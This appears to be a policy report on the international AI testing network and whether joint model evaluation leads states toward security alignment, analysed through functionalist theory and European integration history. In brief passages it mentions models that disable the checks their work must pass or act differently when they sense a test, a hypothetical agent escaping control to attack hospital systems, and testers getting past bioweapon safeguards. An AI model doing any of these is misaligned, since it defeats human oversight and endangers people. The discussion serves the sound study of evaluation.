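# AI safety testing networks and security alignment among states

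## What are the AI testing networks, and what would count as spillover into security?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science develops shared methods for testing advanced AI models. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025. In this report, "the Network" refers to the group under either name.

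Most of the networks' work is technical, such as deciding how to word a test question, how to score an answer, and what to put in a report. But some of the abilities that governments test for, such as skill at breaking into computers or at helping someone make a biological weapon, also interest defence ministries and intelligence agencies. This raises the question of whether governments that start by comparing test methods will end up coordinating their security policies too. Political scientists call it spillover when cooperation on one task creates pressure to cooperate on another. Whether that is happening here depends a good deal on how spillover is defined.

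### Evaluations and the bodies that run them

*Best Practice* (2026), a guidance document issued under the Network's initials, NAAIMES, defines an evaluation as "a set of tasks presented to a model". The simplest kind is a multiple-choice exam. To test how well a model answers graduate-level science questions, an evaluator picks the questions, decides how to phrase the prompts and how much computation to allow for each answer, runs the model on them and scores the results. Where a question has many acceptable answers, the grader uses a rubric that states what a response must contain to earn each score. The grader is often another AI model, and NAAIMES advises evaluators to check its scores against human scores on a sample.

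Nearly all of these choices can change the score. A model given a clumsy prompt may look less able than it is, so evaluators run experiments to draw out what it can do, a step they call capability elicitation. Some models also take shortcuts, such as looking up the answers online or disabling the check that their work has to pass. A model may also behave differently when cues in the input suggest a test. Two competent teams can therefore get different scores from the same model without either making a mistake, which is the practical reason for governments to agree on methods.

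Other evaluations are less like exams. Red-teamers attack a model's safeguards to see whether they hold. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a long task to complete. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only a resource such as internet search. The Network's guidance covers automated tests, mostly of capability, and leaves all three of these methods for later.

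A testing institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, whatever its official name. Britain has an AI Security Institute and France a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, while the American institute is on its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper the Washington think tank CSIS published just before the network's launch, such institutes do basic research, test models together with the companies that build them, and write guidance for government and industry. CSIS thought it unusual for one government body to do all three, and attributed the combination to the technology's rapid development.

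The institutes mostly lack power over the companies. CFG, a European think tank, observed early on in *The global AI safety institute network, explained* that they guide regulation but do not make it. CFG found one exception, the EU's AI Office, which also enforces the EU's AI Act. The British institute is more typical. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on developers' goodwill. It does not ask for that power either. In the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), its staff wrote that they were "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

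The Network's ten institutes are also very unequal, and the United States, home to the leading AI companies, has one of the weaker ones. The American institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

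### How the Network came about

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union took part. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they promised to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". "Frontier" here means the most capable general-purpose models.

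On the second day of the summit, a smaller group met to discuss testing. It consisted of ten countries, the EU and several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China was not part of it. The chair's summary, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), records an agreement to test the next generation of models against "critical national security, safety and societal risks". Governments would work on this with "other governments with aligned interests and relevant capabilities", which is much more selective than "internationally inclusive", a phrase from the same summit. However, they also said they would seek to include more countries.

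The Network grew out of the smaller meeting. On 21 May 2024, at the next summit in Seoul, the same ten countries and the EU endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They declared an ambition to build "an international network among key partners". Possible steps included sharing information about models, monitoring AI harms and safety incidents, creating evaluations jointly and promoting "appropriate research security practices".

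Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced the Network at that summit. When she and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, confirmed the members in September 2024, Kenya had been added, and Germany and Italy, which had both signed in Seoul, were no longer included. Both belong to the EU, which has its own seat, but France is also in the EU and has a separate seat. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then housed the American testing institute. Raimondo's remarks in NIST's *Inaugural Convening of International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco* (2024) give a fair idea of how Washington saw the Network. She presented it as part of "close, thoughtful coordination with our allies and like-minded partners".

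The San Francisco meeting opened on 20 November 2024 with the United States as first chair. NIST's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the American fact sheet for the meeting, reports that the members had already agreed on a mission statement calling the Network "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". They had also agreed on four areas of work: safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to matters such as reading test results, and global inclusion and information sharing. They had finished a first joint test, an exercise in which several institutes run agreed evaluations on the same model and compare results.

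At the same event, the US government announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which brought the US testing institute together with the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other departments. The taskforce's stated aims included keeping the American lead in AI and preventing adversaries from misusing American innovation.

The network changed its name a year later, dropping the word "safety", after a meeting in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, dated 9 December 2025, ministers presented the change as a new focus on the science of measurement, and Britain became Network Coordinator.

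The output since then has consisted of documents about method. In February 2026 the members published the points they had agreed on in San Diego, which Britain's AI Security Institute summarised in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for instance, that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and take account of different languages and cultures. They had not agreed on how much to disclose when a test reveals a dangerous ability. In July 2026 the members, still the same ten, met in Seoul and completed their first full guidance document.

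### What the Network cannot do

Nothing the Network publishes is binding. Its founding texts are statements of intent and mission, and its guidance is advisory, written largely for private firms and other outside evaluators. It has no inspectors and no right to demand a model from a company or enter a data centre, and members that ignore its advice face no penalty. The EU's AI Office has legal powers over developers, but they come from European law, and the other nine members cannot use them.

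The Network cannot extend its own remit by taking decisions, as a body with real authority could. Any spillover into security cooperation would therefore have to come indirectly, through working contacts between officials, shared findings that alarm several governments at once, or a practical need that the technical staff cannot meet alone, such as protecting sensitive test results.

### Four outcomes that people confuse

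Some of the confusion arises because "security" has two meanings. In an institute's name, it usually refers to dangers that AI models create, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. Security alignment means that states coordinate defence, intelligence, export-control or technology-protection policy, usually with a third state in mind. Ten governments could spend a year testing models for knowledge of pathogens without becoming more aligned in this sense.

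The simplest outcome is more technical work. After the Seoul meeting of July 2026, the members said in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that they would go on to agree on practices for testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. The cooperation has grown to cover harder material, but it is still about evaluation.

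Security cooperation among members is a different thing, and it also has an example, or something close to one, in the partnership between the British and Canadian testing institutes. The partnership dates from May 2024, and the two countries renewed it on 13 October 2026. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will exchange staff and coordinate evaluations if they can, which is ordinary work for testing institutes. They will also pass sensitive reporting through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", which connects the partnership to the intelligence-sharing arrangement that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have had for decades. The announcement names no third state as a target, so the partnership is a borderline case on a strict reading of "security alignment".

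Security alignment becomes a bloc only when it hardens into a group with fixed members, shared rules toward outsiders and a rival group. In a hypothetical case, the ten members would close the network to new members, admit to their markets only models that a member institute had tested, and jointly refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that did not accept those tests. China would then form its own testing group with its own certificates, and other countries would have to choose between the two. The treatment of outsiders would make this arrangement a bloc, and common test methods would be only a small part of it.

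Rivals can also make security agreements. This outcome is overlooked most often because it involves the same ministries as the others but serves nearly the opposite purpose. For example, the United States and China might set up an incident channel, an agreed line through which governments notify one another of dangerous AI events. If an AI agent escaped its American developer's control and started attacking hospital computers in China, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing promptly that nobody had ordered the attack and how to stop it. The two countries would still be rivals, and neither would have joined the other's institutions. A network of like-minded states might produce the technical knowledge that such a channel needs, or it might make the rival less willing to communicate.

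### When security ties count as spillover

The question is whether joint AI testing helps bring about security ties that the participating governments would otherwise have formed later, in a weaker form, or not at all. The order of events cannot settle this. If allies first test AI models together and then share intelligence about AI, their alliance may explain both.

The British and Canadian agreement shows how hard the causes are to separate. The two governments describe it as a deepening of their 2024 testing partnership, which is what spillover would look like. But in the same announcement they say that it builds on "our crucial national security partnership", which is far older than any AI institute. They also mention the Five Eyes' joint call in June 2026 for organisations to act on AI-driven cyber risk, so shared alarm about the models' capabilities may have been enough to produce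 the agreement. The testing partnership was also bilateral and began six months before the Network's launch, so even if technical cooperation did play a part, the Network's role is still unclear.

The Network's membership raises a larger difficulty, because nine of its ten members had already met on the second day at Bletchley, a year before the launch, to discuss testing for national security risks, among other things. Kenya is the only addition. A critic can fairly say that the security purpose and the choice of partners came first and that the technical body grew out of them. If so, later security ties among the nine would reveal little about the effects of testing. The American position in 2026 fits that reading. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST says that one of its aims in the Network is to "counter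 authoritarian influence". This brings a government's strategic goal into a technical forum, which is the reverse of spillover. TRAINS does not count as spillover either, because it joined departments of a single government and appeared on the day the Network opened, too early for the Network to have caused it.

Better evidence would be a security tie that the old alliances do not predict. If Kenya and Singapore, say, began to share classified warnings about AI models after their institutes had worked together, existing alliances would explain little of it. The evidence would also be stronger if officials gave a joint test as their reason for a new security arrangement, or if institute staff lobbied for one because their work had stalled without it. Among close allies, the best evidence available is usually a difference in timing or content that the alliance does not explain, such as an intelligence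 channel designed around a problem the testers ran into.

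## What do functionalist and neofunctionalist theories predict?

Political scientists have argued since the 1940s about whether technical cooperation brings governments closer politically or just happens among governments that are already close. Functionalism is the theory that states build peace by cooperating on limited practical tasks under technical bodies. Neofunctionalism, which followed in the 1950s, is the theory that integration in one sector creates pressure to integrate others, mostly through interest groups and officials. The two theories only partly deserve their reputation for predicting that technical bodies grow into political unions. David Mitrany, the best-known functionalist, did not want blocs, and Philippe Schmitter, the neofunctionalist who thought hardest about states outside the group, expected most technical bodies to stay small.

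### Mitrany and the working peace

Mitrany, a Romanian-born political scientist working in London, set out his argument in a 1943 pamphlet, *A Working Peace System*. Rosenboim (2013), in *From the Private to the Public and Back Again*, places the pamphlet among wartime plans for a new international order, many of which proposed a regional or world federation. Mitrany thought that a federation's founders would have to settle the questions governments were least likely to agree on, who belonged and how much power the centre held, before the new body had done anything useful.

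David Mitrany proposed giving a common body only the powers it needed to do a specific job for several countries. The job would also determine which countries joined, so that form followed function. Railways might need a continental organisation, shipping one that spanned several continents, and aviation a worldwide one. One of his models was the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US Congress created in 1933 to build dams and manage a river basin lying across seven states. The agency could work throughout the basin without any change to state boundaries.

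Functionalists expected technical cooperation between governments to lead gradually to peace. In their account, governments hand a task to specialists because no government can do it well alone. The specialists settle disputes by looking at costs and results, which leaves less room for ideology. People who depend on the service want it to continue, and its success encourages governments to set up similar bodies for other tasks. According to Schmitter's *Neo-Neo-Functionalism* (2002), Mitrany thought the beneficiaries would gradually shift their loyalty until they expected more from the international bodies than from their own governments.

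Open membership was important to Mitrany's argument. He objected to regional unions because they bound members together on matters where they had no real shared interest, and separated them from outsiders on matters where they did. On his principle, any country that builds or relies on advanced AI models would have a seat in a body for testing them, and China would be among the first to get one. Membership in a network of "like-minded partners", as Raimondo described this one, depends on politics. Functionalism predicts that technical bodies, if the method works, create ties between rivals, so a testing network that hardened into a bloc would be a failure of the method.

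In *The Functional Approach to World Organization*, Mitrany (1948) wrote, "I do not represent a theory. I represent an anxiety." He also thought that governments could learn from business, which already had working models of cooperation across borders. According to Rosenboim, Mitrany advised Unilever on international politics from 1943 to 1960. He would probably not have been shocked by the testing institutes' reliance on AI companies.

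Functionalism's weak point is its assumption that some questions are purely technical. Ernst Haas, the founder of neofunctionalism, rejected this in *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), a study of the International Labour Organization. He denied that anyone could cleanly separate technical matters from political ones, or welfare from power. AI testing seems to support his view. For example, how many points to give a model for a half-correct answer about growing a virus is a technical question that becomes political when a government uses the score to decide whether a company may sell the model.

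### Three kinds of spillover

Haas had built his alternative a few years earlier in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six countries had put their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority. Leon Lindberg followed in 1963 with a study of the European Economic Community. Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, explain that Haas and Lindberg differed from Mitrany by studying a region rather than the world, giving more weight to elite attitudes than to public support, and treating the common institutions as actors with their own interests.

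Haas defined integration as a process that leads political actors to shift their "loyalties, expectations and political activities toward a new centre". Lindberg left out loyalty and any end point. His definition is easier to satisfy because officials only have to start expecting answers from the new centre and directing their activities toward it.

In neofunctionalist theory, spillover drives integration, and later writers divided spillover into three kinds. Functional spillover occurs when governments find that they cannot reach a goal without a further step, which in turn requires another. For example, a common market in coal and steel could not work properly while each country ran its own transport policy, because the raw materials had to be transported. In AI testing, the chain might start with institutes wanting to compare results on agents. They would need identical computing environments,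 then rules about who may log in, and then perhaps a shared way of vetting those people, which is already close to a security matter.

The more tasks a body has, the more chances there are for spillover. Paul Pierson, cited by Niemann and Schmitter, calculated that four policy areas have six possible pairwise links and eight have twenty-eight. A body that only tests models has few tasks to link, so on this reasoning spillover should be slow.

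A link between tasks also affects policy only once somebody believes in it. When the European Community planned to let people cross its internal borders freely, governments accepted that they would need common policies on visas, asylum and policing. The borders had always been porous, as Niemann and Schmitter point out, so abolishing the checks may have changed less than officials supposed, but their belief in the link was enough to win support for the common policies.

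Political spillover works through national elites. A trade association or ministry finds that it cannot solve a problem at home, takes it to the common institution, learns how things work there, and begins to lobby its own government for more integration. Haas mostly had interest groups in mind, while Lindberg looked at civil servants, thousands of whom met in the Community's committees and, he thought, slowly got used to solving problems together. Niemann and Schmitter list several conditions that can prevent this, such as too little time, distrust of an important member, a public political fight over the issue, or resistance from ministries at home. In AI testing, the obvious lobbyists are the developers, who would rather pass one test than several. That gives them a reason to lobby for common certificates and open markets, but not particularly for a defence agreement.

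Cultivated spillover depends on officials who want their common institution to grow. At the High Authority, and later at the European Commission, officials put together deals in which each government conceded something in one field and gained something in a related one. They also built contacts in ministries and interest groups who would support the next proposal. The Network has no central authority to enlarge, so it offers little scope for cultivated spillover.

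Haas at first thought spillover was more or less automatic. He expected a European political community to form before the end of the twelve-year transition period set by the Treaty of Rome, which created the European Economic Community. Lindberg was more careful, and thought spillover required a task that naturally led to others and member governments willing to continue integrating.

These theories describe how ties deepen among a group's members. They don't explain why those members would act together toward an outsider, whereas security alignment usually concerns a third state.

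### How a group acquires a policy toward outsiders

Schmitter (1969), in *Three Neo-Functional Hypotheses About International Integration*, gave such a reason and called it externalization. In his 2002 restatement, he wrote that integrating states find themselves "increasingly compelled—regardless of original intentions—to adopt common policies" toward countries that do not take part.

A customs union, for example, can lead its members to a joint trade policy toward the rest of the world, even if nobody intended one at the start. Once the members stop taxing one another's goods, an outsider can ship everything through whichever member has the lowest tariff, so they need a common tariff. Foreign exporters then complain about the tariff and want someone to negotiate with, so the members have to agree on a position and send somebody to defend it.

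Something similar could happen with AI tests. If the Network's ten members agreed to accept one another's results, a company whose model had passed in Seoul could sell it in Canada without a second test. A Chinese developer would soon ask whether a test in Shanghai counted. If Canada accepted the Shanghai test and Japan did not, the developer could get its model into Japan by way of Canada, so the members would have a strong reason to agree on one answer.

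That answer would be a shared rule toward outsiders, which is one of the marks of a bloc. Externalization therefore comes closer than any other neofunctionalist idea to predicting a bloc, but it does not fully predict one. The members could agree on a generous rule, such as accepting results from any competent laboratory, or they could invite the outsider to join. A rival group appears only if the rule shuts countries out and they organise in response.

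Schmitter tied externalization to how far integration has advanced. He divided integration into cycles, each of which begins with a crisis that makes the members reconsider what they have agreed. The first signs of externalization appear in the middle cycles, and they are stronger where the common institutions already have broad tasks and real authority. Serious attempts come in the late cycles, when, he thought, outsiders may insist that the group take on duties in defence and security. In 2002 he regarded the European Union as the only plausible candidate for the late stage and doubted that it had got there. A network that publishes voluntary guidance is very far from that stage.

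### Most cooperation stays small

Schmitter expected a much less dramatic outcome in the ordinary case. *A Revised Theory of Regional Integration* (Schmitter, 1970) replaced the single path of growth with a set of possible outcomes. In a crisis, governments can change the range of tasks they handle jointly, the authority of the common body, or both. *The further development of Neofunctionalism until the early 1970s* (Stumpf, 2010) sets out the seven resulting strategies. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

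| Outcome | Range of tasks | Authority of the common body | What it could mean for the Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Grows | Grows | Members add incident reporting and make the Network's decisions binding |
| Spill-around | Grows | Stays the same | Members set up separate groups for cyber and biological risks |
| Build-up | Stays the same | Grows | The test methods become compulsory, but the Network still deals only with testing |
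| Retrenchment | Shrinks | Grows | Members drop some kinds of test and bind themselves on the rest |
| Muddle-about | Grows | Shrinks | Officials discuss more and more subjects, and governments take less notice |
| Spillback | Shrinks | Shrinks | Joint tests stop and only an annual meeting survives |
| Encapsulation | Stays about the same | Stays about the same | Members revise their guidance now and then and change nothing else |

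(The labels have moved around a little. By 2002 Schmitter was using "muddle-about" for members who try to keep cooperation alive without changing its institutions.)

Spill-around looks like the easiest route from the Network to security cooperation, because governments can create another arrangement beside the Network without giving it any new power. The British and Canadian partnership, with its Five Eyes reporting, resembles this, although it began before the Network.

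Encapsulation means cooperation that survives by staying within its original narrow task, and Schmitter thought it the most likely result of any given crisis. Governments look for a solution that meets their minimum common aims, then try to seal the organisation off from further disturbance. After a while, the organisation has satisfied clients who do not want to risk what they have, its staff prefer familiar procedures, and outsiders stop objecting to it. Schmitter wrote that hundreds or even thousands of such arrangements already exist.

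On his account, cooperation grows out of members' disappointment. Members who think they are getting a fair return have no reason to renegotiate. Mildly dissatisfied members may push for new tasks or more central authority, while very dissatisfied members pull back. This implies that if the institutes can compare results without much trouble, the Network should remain a testing network. Security cooperation is more likely to start from a joint test that nearly works but fails because members cannot protect the results than from a run of successes.

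These theories may not apply outside Europe. Joseph Nye's *Comparing Common Markets* (1970) remarks that the original model reflected its origins in Western Europe. Schmitter lists some of the region's advantages: all the member states were democracies, people could organise freely across borders, and another organisation already handled external security. The last of these is a reason to doubt that technical work will produce a defence policy, because Europe's integrators could concentrate on coal, steel and tariffs partly because they did not have to deal with defence.

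### High politics

Stanley Hoffmann made the best-known objection in *Obstinate or Obsolete?* (1966). He argued that Haas and his colleagues had generalised from subjects on which governments can accept losses. A government that does badly in one negotiation over trade or farming can make up the loss in the next. In defence and foreign policy, which Hoffmann called high politics, a serious loss may be permanent, so a government prefers to rely on itself, even at some risk, rather than depend on a common policy it does not control. European states also had different histories and positions in the world, so outside events could as easily divide them as unite them.

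The crisis of 1965–66 seemed to prove Hoffmann right. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, kept his representatives away from the Community's meetings and effectively paralysed it. Later neofunctionalists replied that the common institutions had still gained tasks and authority in the longer run, which is true of markets but much more doubtful for defence. Schmitter conceded much of Hoffmann's argument. He wrote that there was very little room for peaceful manoeuvre in high politics and that most international organisations would get stuck long before they reached it.

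Hoffmann did allow that low politics might gradually encroach on high politics almost unnoticed, and AI testing could be an example. Choosing a rubric for a biology test is low politics, but if the test shows that a model can help an amateur make a weapon, the result immediately becomes a matter of high politics. Hoffmann's argument implies that governments would then take the result away from the testers and handle it through people they already trust.

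Haas himself retreated from the theory. In a new preface to his book in 1968, he admitted that he had neglected the wider world. He also made room for what he called the dramatic political actor, a leader like de Gaulle who does not patiently seek economic gains. By the mid-1970s he had declared regional integration theory obsolescent and thought researchers should study interdependence more broadly. He relented near the end of his life. In his introduction to the 2004 edition, quoted by Niemann and Schmitter, he judged the revised theory "no longer obsolescent".

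Arne Niemann, who led one of the revisions, treats integration as a contest between pressures for it and forces against it. One countervailing force is sovereignty-consciousness, the reluctance of some officials and politicians to give up national powers, which often has roots in a country's traditions. Another is the domestic limits on a government, such as coalition partners, lobbies, the legal system or the structure of the economy, which restrict it more when the members differ a lot. Some of these forces only stall integration, while others reverse it.

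Governments can also anticipate spillover and try to prevent it. In the negotiations over the EU's Amsterdam Treaty in 1996–97, several governments understood the benefits of bringing trade in services under the common trade policy, but feared that the Commission would use the new power to regulate services inside their own countries. This fear helped defeat the proposal. A government worried about where joint AI testing might lead could likewise limit its cooperation by sharing papers on testing methods but not its results.

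These revisions make the theory more believable and harder to refute, because it can now explain either outcome: spillover if cooperation grows, or strong countervailing forces if it stalls. The critic Andrew Moravcsik complained that the revised versions had become too indeterminate to guide research. Schmitter had partly answered this objection by naming results that would count against him. He wrote that if a common body takes on a new role with no earlier rise in tension over its existing work, nobody should call the new role a functional consequence.

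### If the alliance came first

The rival explanation is that security alignment comes first and economic cooperation follows. Joanne Gowa, in *Bipolarity, Multipolarity, and Free Trade* (1989), started from the fact that trade makes both partners richer and that a richer country can spend more on its armed forces. Trade therefore has a security externality: it increases the partner's power, which helps a country if the partner is an ally and harms it if the partner is a rival. Governments that understand this will trade more freely with their allies. Gowa and Edward Mansfield tested the idea in 1993 on trade data from an eighty-year period beginning in 1905. Alliances were associated with much larger trade flows, and the effect was stronger when two great powers dominated the world than when there were several.

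Joseph Grieco reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). He argued that a state cares about both its own gain from a deal and whether its partner gains more. He wrote this as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is the partner's gain and k measures how much the gap matters to the state. Suppose a testing agreement is worth 3 to one country and 5 to the other. If the partner is a trusted ally, k might be 0.2, and the first country values the agreement at 3 − 0.2 × 2, or 2.6. If the partner is a rival, k might be 2, which lowers the value to −1, and the country refuses a deal that would have left it better off in absolute terms. Grieco expected k to be higher for old adversaries, for security matters and for gains that a partner can easily turn into power.

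Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this worry weakens as the number of states grows, because a country that refuses a good deal with one rival falls behind all the others that accept theirs. AI safety also poses a special difficulty, because the externality of testing depends on what the testers share as well as on whom they share it with. Teaching a rival to draw out a model's hacking skills makes the rival more dangerous, but teaching it to notice that one of its own models has escaped control may make everyone safer, including the teacher.

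Gowa's argument and Grieco's fit the Network's membership well. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom are all American treaty allies, and most of the EU's members belong to NATO. That leaves Singapore, which works closely with the American armed forces, and Kenya, which Washington designated a "major non-NATO ally" in June 2024, three months before it confirmed the Network's members. (The status brings military cooperation and no promise of defence.)

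Neofunctionalism would have predicted nearly the same members as an account based on security alignment. The theory presumes developed economies and democratic governments, and it relies on officials who trust one another enough to form shared habits. Rich democracies that trust one another are mostly American allies, so we cannot tell from the membership list which account is right.

Both could be right about different stages. Schmitter called his model a very poor predictor of how integration begins and expected it to do better with each later cycle. Alliances may have decided who attended the San Francisco meeting, while the work itself may shape what the members do next. The later agreements are therefore the evidence worth examining, one at a time.

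### Telling the accounts apart

| Test | Expected if joint testing produced the security tie | Expected if existing alignment produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Joint tests come first, and no plan for the tie is older than they are | Security officials had the plan or the list of partners before the tests |
| Necessity | The testers met a problem that they could not solve without the new agreement | The agreement would be just as useful if nobody tested models together |
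| Who pushed | Institute staff, AI companies or others involved in testing | Defence ministries, intelligence agencies or national leaders |
| Non-allies | Countries that did the testing join, whatever their alliances | Allies join even if they did no testing, and other testers stay out |

Necessity here means what officials believed was necessary at the time, as the European border case shows, so memos and minutes are better evidence than an outsider's later judgement. The test about non-allies comes more from Mitrany than from the neofunctionalists. Schmitter conceded that neofunctionalism explained little about new members, although Haas did mention a "geographical spillover" when Britain, afraid of isolation, drew closer to the Coal and Steel Community.

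In a hypothetical 2027 case, all ten institutes test whether the same model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Four get past its safeguards with a particular set of prompts. The other six cannot check the finding without seeing the prompts, which are themselves dangerous, and the Network has no safe way to send them. The heads of the institutes ask their governments for an encrypted channel and a common secrecy rule. Eight months later, the ten governments sign an agreement that provides both.

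The order of events fits neofunctionalism, provided no ministry had a draft ready beforehand. The testers pushed for the channel, and it includes Kenya and Singapore. Whether the channel was necessary is harder to judge. The four institutes could have shared only their scores, or invited colleagues to read the prompts in a locked room in London. If the staff considered these options and had good reasons to reject them, this is a very clear case of spillover. If nobody considered them, the governments may have wanted the channel for some other purpose.

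A year later, seven of the ten governments (the United States and its six treaty allies) agree to stop selling DNA-synthesis machines to Chinese laboratories. Their announcement cites the joint test, but they had already wanted the controls, and the test gave them a reason they could state in public. A newspaper later obtains a draft of the agreement that defence officials had circulated in 2026, before the test took place. The institutes did not need export controls to run or check any test, and the seven governments did not invite Kenya and Singapore, which had helped with the work. Judged only by the order of public events, the agreement would again look like spillover.

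## Did European technical cooperation lead to common defence?

Western Europe's record does not fit neofunctionalism well, although the theory should do best there because that is where Haas developed it. The six countries that agreed in 1951 to pool their coal and steel also tried to create a common army, but failed. The European Union got a defence fund only in 2021, after Russia had seized Crimea and an American president had cast doubt on NATO.

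### Coal and steel as a security policy

The coal and steel plan came from Jean Monnet, who ran France's economic planning agency. Monnet (1950), in *Discussion paper by Jean Monnet*, warned that people were coming to see another war as unavoidable. He also worried about German industry, because West Germany wanted to raise its steel output from 11 to 14 million tonnes a year. He expected the Americans to insist on the increase and France to give in. French firms, unable to match German prices, would then demand protection, and the pre-war cartels would return. He proposed "determined practical action on one limited but decisive point".

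Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, announced the plan six days later, on 9 May 1950. In his speech, reproduced in the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950*, he promised that pooling coal and steel would make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Both countries needed coal and steel to make weapons, and under the plan neither would control its own supply.

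The Community therefore had a security purpose before it had any staff, so it is a poor example of technical work turning into security policy by accident. Its purpose also differed from security alignment in the usual sense, because it was meant to prevent war between its own members. Monnet argued against simply incorporating West Germany into the Western camp, since this would raise the question of arming the Germans and provoke the Russians.

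Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty in Paris on 18 April 1951. The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951), published by the Luxembourg history archive CVCE, put a nine-member High Authority in charge of the common market in coal and steel. Its members served six-year terms and could not take instructions from any government. The Authority's decisions were binding, and it could tax coal and steel production at up to 1 per cent of its value, which gave it an income that no government could withhold. It could also block mergers, fix maximum prices after consulting the governments and, if the governments agreed, impose production quotas in a slump.

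A common court settled disputes. For example, if a mine in the Ruhr charged French steelworks more than German ones, the High Authority could fine it up to twice the value of the sales. The mine could then appeal to the court's seven judges. Governments could also sue, and an assembly of national parliamentarians could dismiss the whole High Authority by a two-thirds vote.

### The army that France proposed and rejected

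North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and the United States began pressing for German troops to help defend Western Europe. According to historical documents from the UEF, a federalist organisation, France had to produce its own plan or be left out of the discussion. Monnet suggested putting German soldiers into a European force under a common authority, as with coal and steel.

The prime minister, René Pleven, took the idea to the National Assembly on 24 October 1950. His government had hoped that coal and steel would accustom people to a European Community before anyone raised the delicate subject of defence. But he told the deputies that "[w]orld events leave it no option" (Pleven, 1950, *Statement by René Pleven on the establishment of a European army*).

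The six governments signed the coal treaty in 1951 and the treaty for a European Defence Community on 27 May 1952, but the plan for a European army did not arise from the High Authority's work in administering the coal treaty. Pleven had announced the army while that treaty was still under negotiation, and the High Authority did not start work until August 1952.

The planners did borrow their design from the coal and steel community. The U.S. Senate's *European Defense Community Treaty* (1952), an English translation, provides for a council, an assembly, a court and a nine-member Commissariat. Commissariat members would serve six-year terms and take no instructions from governments. The soldiers would wear a common uniform and be at the disposal of NATO's supreme commander. Member states could keep national forces only for a few purposes, such as defending overseas territories, policing and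 guarding the head of state.

Four of France's five partners ratified the treaty, and Italy waited to see what France would do. Successive French governments put off the ratification vote. Pierre Mendès France, who became prime minister in June 1954, asked the other five to give the treaty's common institutions less power over governments. They refused, and he chose not to make the ratification vote a vote of confidence in his government.

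On 30 August 1954, opponents in the National Assembly used a procedural motion to reject the treaty without a full debate. The motion passed by 319 votes to 264, according to CVCE's *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty*. If 28 deputies had switched sides, the debate would have continued, though the treaty might still have failed. The newspaper report *Final Vote* quotes Édouard Herriot, a former prime minister, warning the deputies that the Community "would mean the end of France".

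The historian Emmanuel Mourlon-Druol gives three reasons for the defeat. The threat seemed smaller, because Stalin had died in March 1953 and the fighting in Korea had stopped that July. Opposition had grown in the country and in the Assembly, where the elections of June 1951 had strengthened the Gaullists and weakened the pro-European parties. The plan had also changed. Pleven had wanted German soldiers without a German defence ministry, but German negotiators had won the right to one.

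Communists and Gaullists both called the treaty a surrender of sovereignty. Some deputies objected to any German rearmament so soon after the occupation, or to joining a European army without Britain. France was also losing a war in Indochina, and nationalists feared that the treaty would further weaken the French army. CVCE adds that American pressure to ratify irritated many deputies.

In December 1951, the same National Assembly had approved the treaty creating a supranational authority for coal and steel, less than three years before it rejected a very similar authority for defence. Comparing the two votes supports Hoffmann's view that governments guard defence more jealously than trade, but the comparison is imperfect because the fear of a Soviet attack had faded between them.

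### NATO and Euratom

Western Europe got its common defence from NATO, which twelve countries founded in April 1949, a year before Schuman's speech. Five of the six coal and steel countries were founding members. After the French vote, the governments brought West Germany into a looser body, the Western European Union, and in May 1955 into NATO. As Mourlon-Druol points out, this gave the Germans much more than the rejected treaty would have. NATO was the outside provider of security that Schmitter counted among Western Europe's advantages.

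The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, would have been a natural place for spillover, since power stations and bombs rely on the same physics. The six countries founded it in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear power. Its inspectors check that nuclear material is used only as its owners have declared, but the treaty bars them from inspecting material being prepared for military use. France tested its own bomb in 1960, and Euratom had no say. Euratom still does research, safety work and inspections, which makes it a good example of encapsulation.

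An AI testing agreement could have a similar boundary. Governments might let partners examine commercial models but not military ones, and the two kinds of work could continue separately for decades.

### How the European Commission entered defence

The later evidence supports neofunctionalism better. The European Commission, the EU's executive and the High Authority's successor, had almost no role in defence until the 2000s. The treaties left defence to national governments and barred the common budget from paying for military operations. Haroche (2018), in *The European Defence Fund*, used 23 interviews with officials, parliamentarians and people in the arms industry to reconstruct how the Commission gained a role despite these limits.

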